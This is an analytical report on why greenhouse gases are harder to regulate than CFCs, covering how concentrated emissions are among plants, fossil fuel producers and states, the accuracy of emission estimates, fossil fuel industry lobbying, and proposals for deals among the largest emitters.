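Land use is the hardest part to measure, and the estimates are too uncertain to run a quota system on. EDGAR's estimate for 2025 is a net 0.9 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual assessment by an international group of scientists, projects 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2026, of which 38.2 billion are fossil, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). That leaves 5.1 billion for land use. Lancellotti and colleagues estimate 15.7 billion for 2024. Much of the disagreement is probably over how much forest growth to subtract, since EDGAR's figure for deforestation is 3.7 billion tonnes before anything is subtracted.

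### From farms to power plants

Climate TRACE, a coalition of nonprofits, universities and technology companies, tries to list every source of greenhouse gases in the world. Its first list of individual facilities, in November 2022, had about 72,000 entries. According to Climate TRACE's *About the Coalition*, the list grew to 352 million a year later and to 901 million by late 2026. Emissions rose only slightly in those years, so most of the list's growth must have come from wider coverage and from dividing sources more finely. The coalition's website also groups the 901 million into about 2.8 million larger sources, and either figure could be called the number of emitters.

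Most of these sources are tiny. The Transition Pathway Initiative's *Latest Carbon Performance data for food producers and coal mining companies* (2026) cites an estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that farms emitted 8.1 billion tonnes in 2023. That averages 13.5 tonnes for each of 600 million farms. Dividing Lancellotti and colleagues' total for the power sector by the 11,575 power plants that Climate TRACE lists gives about 1.4 million tonnes per plant. An average power plant emits about as much as 100,000 average farms.

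Lancellotti and colleagues' estimates for individual power plants range from almost nothing to 35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is about 25 times the average. About 93 percent of China's coal-fired capacity is in 1,885 plants, according to *Technology interactions reshape the economics of China's coal power decarbonization* (2026). A regulator who visited eight each working day could inspect them all in a year.

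Heavy industry is similar. The world has roughly a thousand large steel mills, several thousand cement plants and about 700 refineries. In one American state with many refineries and petrochemical plants, 190 industrial facilities emitted 130 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2019, and 42 of them produced three-quarters of it, according to *Design Insights for Industrial CO2 Capture, Transport, and Storage Systems* (2024).

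A rule for large plants would thus cover perhaps 40 percent of emissions and apply to tens of thousands of sites. That is far more than the two dozen firms that EPA wrote to about CFCs in 1987, but far fewer than billions.

### The companies that extract the fuel

The Carbon Majors database lists emissions further upstream, by producer. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute first published it in 2013, and the research group InfluenceMap now maintains it. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes 80 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement to 166 active producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. The four largest are Saudi Aramco (4.28 percent), Coal India (3.92), China's CHN Energy (3.91) and the National Iranian Oil Company (3.13).

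The database assigns emissions to a company by multiplying its production by standard factors. Carbon Majors' *Methodology* gives 371.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a barrel of oil, after a deduction for oil that ends up in products such as plastics. A company that pumps a million barrels a day produces 365 million barrels a year, which account for 135.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Flaring, venting and methane leaks add 7.4 percent, or 10 million tonnes, for a total of about 146 million. The company's customers release over 90 percent of that total.

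Across the whole Carbon Majors database, the customers' share of emissions is around 88 percent. Oil companies object to being blamed for these emissions. ConocoPhillips' *Addressing Scope 3 emissions* points out that the company does not control how others process its oil, and that Scope 3 accounting can count the same emissions twice. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, compared this accounting to "holding McDonald's responsible for the weight of its customers", according to illuminem's *Exxon-backed coalition sets out goals to fix carbon accounting*. The ExxonMobil-backed coalition wants a ledger in which each unit of carbon passes from seller to buyer along with the product. NewClimate Institute's *Why Scope 3 emissions accounting matters* argues that such a ledger would let heavy emitters transfer their responsibility to their customers.

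The double-counting objection is weaker against Carbon Majors than against company reports. The database counts only what each company extracts and leaves out oil it buys from others to refine or resell. State companies often report everything their country produces, including the share that belongs to foreign partners, so the compilers reduce those figures. The database also doesn't add producers' emissions to those of drivers, which would count the same carbon twice.

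The choice of stage can still greatly change a company's share. Shell estimated in a confidential 1988 report that its products had caused 3.9 percent of the world's fossil fuel emissions in 1984. The Climate Accountability Institute's figure for the same year is 2.1 percent. Shell counted what left its refineries, including oil other companies had pumped, and did not deduct oil used for purposes other than energy.

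A rule applied to fuel producers would limit carbon emissions, whoever deserves the blame for them, because nearly all the carbon in burned fuel ends up in the air. People burn most fuel within months of its extraction, so a cap on fuel production, unlike the cap on CFCs, would not leave a large stock to leak for decades.

### Oil companies and CFC makers compared

No source gives each company's share of world CFC production, but the available figures set a minimum. DuPont had nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s, say 24 percent, and the companies in the trade association's 1981 survey made 84 percent of the two main gases. The HHI is lowest if the other companies in the survey split the remaining 60 percent evenly. On that assumption, the comparison looks like this:

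| | CFC makers, about 1980 | Fossil fuel and cement producers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest producer | 24% | 4.3% |
| Top-four share | at least 35% | 15% |
| HHI | at least 790 | about 125 |
| Equal-sized equivalent | at most 13 | 80 |
| Producers behind about 80% of output | fewer than 20 | 166 |

The CFC column is approximate because it mixes capacity with production and uses figures from different years. Even so, by the HHI, CFC makers were at least six times as concentrated as fossil fuel producers are today. An agreement among the four largest fuel producers would cover only 15 percent of the carbon dioxide.

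Fossil fuel production has become somewhat more concentrated. InfluenceMap finds that it took 38 companies to account for half of the emissions five years earlier, and more than 40 between 2005 and 2013. Mergers explain part of the change, and the largest producers have grown. About two-thirds of the companies in the top half of the ranking increased their emissions in 2024, compared with 28 percent in the bottom half.

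The table also combines industries that sell different products. Carbon Majors covers 85 oil producers, 86 gas producers and 104 coal producers, with many companies in more than one group. Coal India does not compete with Saudi Aramco to sell motor fuel, and a cap on oil alone could lead some users to burn more gas or coal. By contrast, the same plants usually produced both CFC-11 and CFC-12, which made it easier to limit them together.

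The table's most important omission is who owns the producers. State-owned companies account for about 54 percent of global fossil fuel and cement carbon dioxide, and investor-owned companies for 24 percent. The ten largest companies all belong wholly or mostly to governments. ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips together account for only 5.5 percent, although most people in rich countries would probably think of them first.

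The American government could sign a treaty and then impose its terms on DuPont, a private company. Saudi Arabia's government would have to impose a limit on a company it owns and depends on for income. The French state likewise controlled the parent of Atochem, the CFC maker that opposed the Montreal treaty until the end of the talks, though a single case is weak evidence.

Grouping state-owned companies by owner makes the upstream stage look much more concentrated than it does in the table. The 31 Chinese companies in the database, many of them state-owned, account for 22.8 percent of global emissions. Treated as a single actor, they would add about 520 to the HHI, four times the total for all companies counted separately. However, the governments that own such companies are also the ones that would have to enforce the rules.

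### Gases that do and do not pass through a few hands

Fossil carbon dioxide and methane from fossil fuel operations make up more than three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions, excluding land use. Nearly all of these emissions can be traced to a mine, an oil or gas field, or a large industrial plant. This includes emissions from transport and heating because their fuel comes from the same producers, even though they involve more machines than any other source.

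Like CFCs, fluorinated gases are made in relatively few plants but leak from many machines. Climate TRACE has only national estimates for these gases, but that matters little if regulation applies to production.

The energy sector causes around 40 percent of the methane that human activity releases, according to the International Energy Agency's annual report, *Global Methane Tracker 2026*. GreentechLead's *Global Methane Emissions Remain Near Record Highs in 2025 Despite Climate Pledges* cites the agency's figure of 124 million tonnes from fossil fuel operations in 2025, including 45 million from oil operations. If each tonne of methane is counted as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the 124 million tonnes equal about 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 6 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions.

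These leaks vary widely from site to site. Climate TRACE compared 398 American coal mines and found that the worst released 29 times as much methane per tonne of coal as the best. A tax on the carbon in coal would treat both mines alike, as does Carbon Majors, which applies one standard leakage factor to all coal. Regulators therefore have to control methane at the site itself, but the number of sites is manageable and the owners can often afford to fix the leaks. Norway bans flaring except in emergencies and taxes both flaring and venting. The IEA estimates that methane from oil and gas operations would fall by more than 90 percent if every country matched Norway's rate of emissions. It also estimates that about 30 percent of the possible cuts in fossil fuel methane would pay for themselves at 2025 energy prices.

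Farming and land use are the exception because their emissions are hard to regulate through a few suppliers. A tax on nitrogen fertilizer at the factory would cover some of the nitrous oxide, but the amount a field emits also depends on the soil, the weather and when the farmer spreads the fertilizer. Cattle produce methane in their stomachs, so no supplier sells it. There are fewer dairies and slaughterhouses than farms, but they know only how much milk or meat an animal produced, not how much methane it emitted. Clearing a forest may need only basic tools, such as a chainsaw and matches.

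### How accurately each stage can be measured

Fuel accounts are the simplest method. Refineries and importers record their sales for tax and business reasons, and a standard factor is used to calculate carbon dioxide emissions from those sales. Burning a liter of gasoline emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, whether the car is new or old. Errors come mainly from false or missing sales records and, with coal, from differences in quality. Carbon Majors uses 1,203 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne of lignite and 2,622 for anthracite, so an estimate for a company that reported only tonnes of "coal" could be off by a factor of two.

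A stack monitor uses one instrument to measure the concentration of a gas in a chimney and another to measure the speed of the flow. Multiplying the two gives hourly emissions. American power plants installed these monitors for the sulfur dioxide program. They are practical for a few thousand chimneys but not for a billion exhaust pipes.

Satellites promise to check plants that have no monitors or whose owners do not publish the readings. In most cases, Climate TRACE does not measure a plant's carbon dioxide directly. It estimates

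emissions = capacity × capacity factor × emission factor

where the capacity factor is the fraction of its maximum output that the plant actually produces. For some plants, a machine-learning model estimates this fraction from satellite images. For others, the coalition has used a national average.

Suppose a coal plant has a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and emits one tonne per megawatt-hour. Running at full power all year, it would produce 8.76 million megawatt-hours. An estimate that assumes the national average capacity factor of 50 percent would put its emissions at 4.38 million tonnes. If the plant ran only 20 percent of the time, it emitted 1.75 million tonnes, and the estimate is 2.5 times the actual figure. For a plant that ran more than average, the estimate would be too low. These errors could offset each other, so the national total could be accurate even if most of the individual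 figures were wrong.

This seems to have happened in the United States. In *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2024) compared Climate TRACE's estimates with their own data. The two agreed to within 20 percent for only 151 of the 1,726 plants where Climate TRACE had not used its machine-learning approach. They attributed the differences mainly to the national average capacity factor.

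Lancellotti and colleagues, who belong to the coalition, report an average error of 1.25 million tonnes a year across 7,163 power plants. That is nearly as much as the average plant emits, although the plants they tested may be larger than average. An error of this size would rarely hide one of the biggest plants, but it makes the estimates for small plants close to useless for enforcement. The power sector also has the best data. Peer-reviewed methods cover 99 percent of Climate TRACE's power emissions but only 37 percent of its manufacturing emissions.

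Emissions from vehicles are even harder to measure. In 2026 Kevin Gurney reported that Climate TRACE underestimates carbon dioxide from cars and trucks in American cities by an average of 70 percent, according to Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE*. Gurney also leads the laboratory behind the Vulcan Project, the rival dataset used for the comparison, which has an uncertainty of about 14 percent, according to Gizmodo's *This AI-Powered Carbon Emissions Database Has an Embarrassing Error, Study Claims*. That uncertainty is much too small to explain a 70 percent gap. A government could get a better estimate of its drivers' carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel they buy.

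National inventories combine such records into a total for each country. Lancellotti and colleagues reviewed 20 global datasets and found that all of them relied at least partly on self-reported information. Fifteen were checked for accuracy mainly by comparison with other datasets. This can miss errors, because several datasets draw on the same energy statistics and so repeat the same mistakes. Some countries have hardly reported. The latest inventories that Iran and Algeria had submitted to the UN dated from 2000, and Qatar's from 2007, yet the state oil and gas companies of these three countries account for more than 5 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide.

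The totals also differ. For 2025, Climate TRACE (2026) estimates 60.6 billion tonnes excluding land use, 12 percent more than EDGAR. The difference of 6.5 billion tonnes is larger than EDGAR's figure for the United States. Methane could explain about a third of the gap if both databases give it the same weight.

Measurements of the air settled a similar argument about CFC-11, which has no natural sources and breaks down slowly and predictably. They are less help with carbon dioxide, because land and oceans absorb about half of what people emit, and the amount changes with the weather. The land took up much less in 2024 because of El Niño, and its uptake recovered in 2025. If governments and companies together hid 1 percent of fossil emissions, or 382 million tonnes a year, the concentration in the air would rise by only about 0.025 parts per million more each year, which natural variation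 would easily hide.

### Taxing fuel suppliers instead of drivers

Suppose a country has 20 million cars that each burn 1,000 liters of gasoline a year. Together they emit 46 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The government wants to charge $50 a tonne, or 11.5 cents a liter, which should raise $2.3 billion a year if people drive as much as before.

| | Collected from drivers | Collected from fuel suppliers |
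|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 20 million | 10 |
| Average payment a year | $115 | $230 million |
| Assumed cost per account | $20 | $1 million |
| Total cost of collection | $400 million | $10 million |
| Share of revenue | 17% | 0.4% |
| Gain from hiding a tenth of the fuel | $11.50 | $23 million |

Collecting from drivers would mean reading 20 million odometers or checking 20 million sets of receipts. An audit costing more than $11.50 would lose money even if it caught a driver hiding a tenth of the fuel. The ten suppliers have a far stronger motive to cheat, but the government could station an auditor at each refinery all year and still collect more than the auditors cost. It could also compare each supplier's sales with its crude oil purchases and with what filling stations say they bought.

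Because many oil wells are abroad, the country would tax refineries and importers instead. It would refund the tax on exports, just as the Montreal Protocol subtracts exports when calculating a country's consumption. It might also refund the tax on oil that goes into plastics or on carbon dioxide that a factory captures and buries, and each refund would need its own checks. Many governments already collect fuel duties from refineries or wholesalers. The European Union has adopted an emissions trading system for road and heating fuel that requires suppliers, rather than motorists and households, to hold the permits.

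If the suppliers pass on the whole charge, drivers pay the same price at the pump under either system, so they have the same reason to drive less or buy an electric car. The government deals with ten companies instead of 20 million drivers, but each driver still pays about $115 a year.

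## Fossil fuel companies as organized opponents

A carbon tax on ten large fuel suppliers is cheap to collect, but it gives those companies a reason to fight the tax, and by Olson's logic they can organize far more easily than 20 million drivers. American industry organized against carbon limits early on, but oil and gas companies were only a small part of its best-known lobby, which also included some of the biggest users of fossil fuels.

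### The Global Climate Coalition

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. A year later the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, set up the Global Climate Coalition. Governments had just agreed on mandatory cuts in CFCs, and the coalition's members wanted to avoid similar cuts for carbon dioxide. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reconstructed the coalition's history from tax filings, membership lists, congressional testimony, press reports and a few interviews.

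The coalition started with 16 companies and trade associations and had 79 by June 1991. On average, electric utilities made up about 22 percent of the members, and coal, steel and rail companies another 22 percent. Oil and gas organizations made up 15 percent, though one of them, the American Petroleum Institute, represented all the major oil companies. Chemical and transportation companies made up 12 percent each.

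The trade associations these members already belonged to probably did more to bring them together than market concentration did. Even the largest fossil fuel producers have too small a market share to gain most of the benefit from a campaign. But an association that already collects dues for other services can add climate lobbying at little extra cost.

Membership was cheap, with dues in 1994 ranging from $2,500 to $10,000 per company. The coalition's recorded spending came to $8.3 million, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997. That total leaves out the years before 1994, when the manufacturers' association paid the bills. It also seems to leave out the most expensive campaign. In September 1997 the coalition and several trade associations formed a separate group, which launched $13 million of advertising against the planned Kyoto treaty. In the ads, the group warned of higher gasoline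 prices and complained that developing countries would not have to cut their emissions.

The coalition also commissioned economic studies. The first, in 1989, estimated that cutting carbon emissions by 20 percent by 2000 would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. An economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies later admitted that they deliberately did not examine the full cost of inaction.

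In December 1995, the coalition's own scientists wrote in an internal draft that human-caused warming was an established fact and that nearly all the arguments against it were false. The coalition kept telling the public that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts. It also joined an attack on Ben Santer, lead author of a key chapter in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Critics accused Santer of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman rebutted the charge, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996.

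### What it achieved against Kyoto

The coalition claimed credit for several victories. The 1992 climate convention contained no binding cuts, and President Clinton's 1993 climate plan relied on voluntary measures. In March 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. An official's talking points for a meeting with the coalition that June included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you."

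This evidence is suggestive, but the people who supplied it had reasons to exaggerate. The coalition needed its members to keep paying, its public relations firm wanted new clients, and officials often flatter the lobbyists they meet.

The effect of lobbying on the Senate vote of July 1997 is also hard to judge. Senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The coalition had helped the resolution's sponsors, Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, round up support, and its chief executive reported weekly meetings with members of Congress. But even if lobbying had won over 40 of those 95 senators, the resolution would have passed without them. The coalition's best advantage may have been the constitutional requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty, which meant that opponents needed only 34 senators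 to block one.

Abroad, the coalition mostly failed after 1992. It sent 25 delegates to the 1995 Berlin conference, where governments agreed to negotiate binding targets anyway. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, though without the United States. Brulle also notes that other industry coalitions, large companies and conservative think tanks were fighting climate policy at the same time, so historians can't easily isolate the coalition's effect. At most, the coalition probably strengthened opposition that already existed in the Senate.

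The coalition's members stopped contributing once they thought they had won. In 1998 it tried to raise money for another campaign against Kyoto, but most companies assumed the Senate would block ratification anyway. BP had left in 1996, and most of the other big oil companies and carmakers left over the next few years, partly under pressure from shareholders and campaigners. The coalition announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded.

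### Exxon's temperature forecasts

Exxon had its own climate scientists, and their forecasts turned out to be good. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. They found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with the warming that followed. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections.

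A forecast can get the temperature right by luck if its scientists misjudge both future emissions and the climate's sensitivity to them. The researchers therefore ran a second test, which measures warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap:

implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF

ΔT is the temperature change, ΔF is the extra heating in watts per square meter, and 3.7 is the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a forecast was based on carbon dioxide rising from 340 to 410 parts per million. ΔF is then 5.35 × ln(410 ÷ 340), or about 1.0. If the forecast warming was 0.5°C, the model's implied warming was about 1.85°C per doubling.

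A projection passed if its difference from the observations was within the margin of error. Some documents contained several scenarios in one graph, so the researchers counted the results in two ways:

| Test | Individual projections that passed | Separate graphs and tables that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming relative to heating | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

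The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C, about the same as those of university and government scientists. The researchers also calculated a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent for warming over time. Hansen's 1988 forecasts scored between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the scenario.

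The company's leaders told the public something different. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still stressed uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Two of the study's researchers disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon didn't keep all of this research secret. The forecasts are scientists' predictions about the climate, so they don't show what Exxon's managers expected to happen to profits. Exxon's scientists understood global warming about as well as DuPont's Steed and McFarland understood ozone loss, so scientific understanding can't explain why the two companies acted differently.

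### Owners with no way out

Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, argue that climate politics is a conflict between owners of two kinds of assets. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, lose value if governments cut emissions. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as beach houses and fisheries, lose value if governments don't. Each group's political power depends partly on what its assets are worth, so a policy that makes coal mines less valuable also weakens the coal lobby later.

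The authors also consider how easily owners can move their money into other assets. A bank can sell its oil shares in an afternoon, but an oil company has its money in reserves, drilling equipment and refineries that have little other use. They call a conflict "existential" when a policy threatens to wipe out assets that the owner can't replace. They expect more such conflicts as climate damage and climate policy increase.

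Their history of the conflict fits the coalition's record less well. They write that fossil fuel interests put little effort into fighting environmentalists until the late 1990s, relying instead on their economic importance and on casting doubt on the science. But the Global Climate Coalition had reached its peak membership by 1991.

Green's later work adds a third group, the owners of assets that gain from decarbonization, such as wind farms and battery factories. According to the University of Toronto's *Existential Politics*, a summary of Green's book, these owners are still fewer and politically weaker than owners of fossil fuel assets. Oil companies in the 1990s faced no rival industry of similar size.

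Workers can also stand to lose from regulation. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger argues that carbon-intensive industries influence the left through labor unions and the right through business groups, so they keep their influence when the government changes. For example, Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition* (2019) describes a network of opponents that includes the United Mine Workers, manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, although all three were less central to it than the electric utilities.

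CFC production had few workers to defend it, with fewer than 150 in Canada. By contrast, the company that runs the coal mine and power plants in the Polish city of Bełchatów employs 8,000 people, and the rest of the city's 60,000 residents depend on it indirectly, according to Colgan and colleagues.

### Free-riding and voters

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger argue that governments adopt or reject climate policies mainly because of which groups win political fights at home, whether or not other countries act. Many scholars have instead blamed the slow progress on free-riding, in which each country leaves the costly cuts to others. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed the evidence for this view and found it weak. Other rich countries, for example, went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States pulled out.

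Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that this was a poor test, because the standard free-riding model does not predict that countries will do nothing without a treaty or that they will copy one another. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it in one country. A selfish government there would still make any cut that costs less than $10 a tonne, regardless of what its neighbors did. It would free-ride by neglecting the cuts that cost between $10 and $100, even though the world as a whole would gain from them.

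A better test would be whether countries pay more than their own share of the damage. EPA estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about $190 of damage worldwide. The European Union produces about a sixth of the world's economic output, so its share of that damage might be around $30. Its carbon price averaged more than €80 that year. This suggests that Europe did more than it would have done out of self-interest alone, although damage doesn't follow income closely and the carbon price covers only some emissions. In *Reply*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained that their critics still had no empirical evidence of free-riding.

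In a laboratory experiment by the economist Scott Barrett, players promised chips toward a common goal and could see how much the others gave. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that most gave less than they had promised and barely more than they would have without this scrutiny. But the players faced no opposition from a domestic coal industry, so the experiment can't show whether such opposition matters more in practice than countries' own reluctance to contribute.

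The two explanations are also compatible. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* points out that fossil fuel producers can either pass the cost of a policy on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. Governments that face strong producers at home then have little to offer in international negotiations.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether voters care what other countries do. Tingley and Tomz asked people in 26 countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did, but considerable support for economic sanctions against polluters. But experiments by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found that people liked a climate agreement more when more countries joined it. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten large emitting countries and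 found that a government's pledge increased support for ambitious policy abroad only if the pledge was unconditional.

Voters can also reject a carbon price without much opposition from oil companies. In 2016, about 59 percent of voters in Washington State opposed a carbon tax that the oil industry had hardly campaigned against. Two years later, oil companies paid for most of a $31 million campaign against a carbon fee in the state, and about 57 percent voted no. The revenue would have been spent differently under the two proposals, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little sign that the industry's campaign decided the result.

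### Why DuPont could profit and coal companies could not

A company comes out ahead from a ban if its profit from the replacement is larger than the profit it gives up. If the old product earns it *P*, the whole market for replacements earns *S*, and it expects to capture a share *c* of that market, it gains when

c × S > P

Suppose a chemical company earns $10 million a year from CFCs and expects to capture half of a replacement market worth $60 million a year in profit. Switching would increase its annual profit by $20 million. An oil company that earns $10 billion a year from oil and expects to capture 1 percent of a clean energy market worth $60 billion a year in profit would lose $9.4 billion a year by switching. It would need about 17 percent of the new market to break even.

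CFC makers could expect a large share of the market for HFCs, which required similar raw materials and skills and were sold to the same refrigerator and air conditioner manufacturers. Alternatives to fossil fuels, such as solar panels, batteries and heat pumps, mostly come from other industries. Oil companies have useful experience for offshore wind and underground carbon storage, but their investment plans suggest they expect to earn more from oil. In February 2025, BP cut more than $5 billion a year from its planned low-carbon spending and increased its budget for oil and gas.

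DuPont and Hoechst earned very little of their revenue from CFCs, so even a failed investment in substitutes would not have threatened them. Most coal companies, by contrast, sell little besides coal.

Limiting output can be profitable for fossil fuel producers. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, restrict production to keep prices up. A carbon tax, however, reduces demand for oil, and the government keeps the revenue. A treaty that gave producers shrinking quotas could raise prices for a while, as it might have for CFC makers, but the producers would eventually be unable to sell the rest of their reserves.

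State ownership makes the problem harder when a government depends on oil income, as Saudi Arabia's does. Colgan and colleagues interpret Saudi efforts to undermine an IPCC report on limiting warming to 1.5°C as an attempt to stop all countries from acting. They reason that a free-rider would want other countries to cut their emissions.

State-controlled companies can still move away from fossil fuels. Denmark's DONG Energy, an oil and gas company, built up a large offshore wind business, sold its oil and gas fields in 2017 and renamed itself Ørsted. The Danish government, however, depended far less on oil income than the Saudi government does.

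### Lobbying and policy reversals to 2026

Fossil fuel lobbying now costs far more than the Global Climate Coalition did. Colgan and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total together spent more than $200 million a year on climate-related lobbying. Winters (2026) reports in *The fossil fuel industry is spending record amounts* that environmental groups counted more than $17 million in recent lobbying by oil and gas companies in California alone. The California figure is about twice the coalition's entire recorded spending, though the two figures cover different activities and are not adjusted for inflation.

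*The Billion Dollar Deal* (2026), a report by Democrats on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, says that in April 2024 Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, asked oil and gas executives for $1 billion for his campaign and offered tax breaks and deregulation. It estimates that the industry contributed hundreds of millions of dollars and received benefits worth hundreds of billions. These figures come from Trump's political opponents, and they don't establish that his administration would have acted differently without the money.

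One of the industry's targets was a fee Congress had created in 2022 on excess methane from large oil and gas operations. In 2025 a new Congress canceled the rule that put the fee into effect, then postponed the fee until 2034. *How the Oil Industry Is Pushing EPA to 'Effectively Gut' Methane Rules* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how closely the industry followed the bill that postponed the fee. Companies then turned to EPA's remaining methane rules. They wanted to keep the rules in name but remove the provisions that made them effective, according to *'And Not Much More'*, an investigation by Fieldnotes, a group that monitors the oil industry.

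The industry also tried to limit what courts could do. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over climate damage. *Trump and Republicans Join Big Oil's All-Out Push* (Drugmand, 2025) reports that by October 2025 industry groups, Republican officials and the president were all trying to block such cases. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. On November 18, 65 senators voted to end debate on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, but this did not pass the bill. *Climate and Environmental Advocates Condemn Key Senate Vote of BAAJA* (Oil Change International, 2026) called the bill a massive giveaway to oil companies.

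Control of Congress and the White House changed between 2022, when Congress created the methane fee, and 2025, when Congress postponed it. The industry's concentration changed little over that period, so it can't explain the timing of these reversals.

### Energy companies that asked for rules

Some large energy companies have supported climate regulation. In 2007 BP America, ConocoPhillips and Duke Energy, a large electric utility, joined environmental groups in asking Congress for a national limit on greenhouse gases with tradable permits. In 2009 the House passed such a bill, which would have given away most of the permits at first, with a large share going to electric utilities and only about 2 percent to oil refiners. BP and ConocoPhillips left the alliance in February 2010, and ConocoPhillips said the legislation treated refineries unfairly. Duke, which stood to receive more, stayed.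 This fits Oye and Maxwell's argument that companies support rules that compensate them.

DuPont was also a founding member of that alliance, although one of its employees had given the Global Climate Coalition's first testimony to Congress in July 1989. DuPont owned the oil company Conoco from 1981 until the late 1990s, so it had a large stake in oil at the time of the testimony and none by 2007. Its position changed in line with its assets, but scientific evidence and public opinion had also changed by then.

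Exxon's support for a carbon tax was less convincing. Colgan and colleagues see it as a way to avoid stricter and more expensive rules. In 2021, undercover reporters for Greenpeace UK filmed Exxon lobbyist Keith McCoy calling the tax a good talking point and predicting that it would never happen. Exxon's chief executive said the comments did not represent the company's position.

BP was the largest donor to the campaign against Washington State's 2018 carbon fee, but it supported the emissions cap that the state legislature passed in 2021. Voters kept the law in 2024 by about 62 to 38 percent. Norway has taxed carbon dioxide from its offshore oil and gas platforms since 1991, and its mostly state-owned oil company still operates under the tax. But the tax applies to emissions from producing the oil, which are small compared with those from burning it, and Norway sells most of its oil abroad.

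Large companies may also want regulation when it costs them less than it costs their competitors. BP, Shell and ExxonMobil publicly opposed the first Trump administration's plan to weaken methane rules, while many smaller producers, for whom leak inspections are relatively more expensive, supported it. In 2026, the industry was trying to save the federal system for reporting greenhouse gas emissions but weaken its methane requirements, according to *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026). Companies relied on the system, for example, to claim tax credits for storing carbon dioxide underground.

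## Climate deals among the largest emitting states

Fewer than 200 governments sign climate treaties on behalf of all the companies, drivers and farmers on their territory. Nearly all of these governments take part in the UN climate talks, which work by consensus, so a handful of objectors can stop a decision. Yet 20 countries produce about four-fifths of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Some scholars have therefore proposed that the largest emitters first make a "minilateral" deal among themselves and let other countries join later. Governments have tried several versions of this since 2005.

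### A few states emit most of the gas

The country table in EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025) covers fossil carbon dioxide in 2024. The totals depend a little on whether the European Union counts as one emitter or as 27:

| Share of world fossil CO₂, 2024 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members counted separately | 60% | 69% | 80% |
| EU counted as one | 64% | 74% | 84% |

If the EU is counted as one emitter, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is about 1,400, the same as for seven emitters of equal size. China accounts for nearly four-fifths of that score.

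The ranking for all greenhouse gases is similar. Argus Media gives China 29.5 percent of the 2025 total, the United States 11.1, India 8.3, the EU 5.8, Russia 4.8 and Indonesia 2.5. These six have half the world's population, according to EDGAR's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026). Each additional emitter adds little. Even with Brazil and Japan included, the top eight produced only 66 percent of the 2024 total, according to EU Reporter.

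CFC production was only somewhat more concentrated among states than carbon dioxide emissions are. Twenty-two countries made CFCs in 1986. The next year, the European Community and the United States made 618,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. If producers outside the industry survey still made 16 percent of the world total, as they did in 1981, the Community and the United States together made about 64 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for CFC-producing states would then be at least 2,170, about one and a half times the figure for carbon dioxide. The difference in concentration between CFC companies and fossil fuel companies is much larger. If the number of negotiating states were the main obstacle, climate talks should have been only somewhat harder than the ozone talks.

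### The case for a small room

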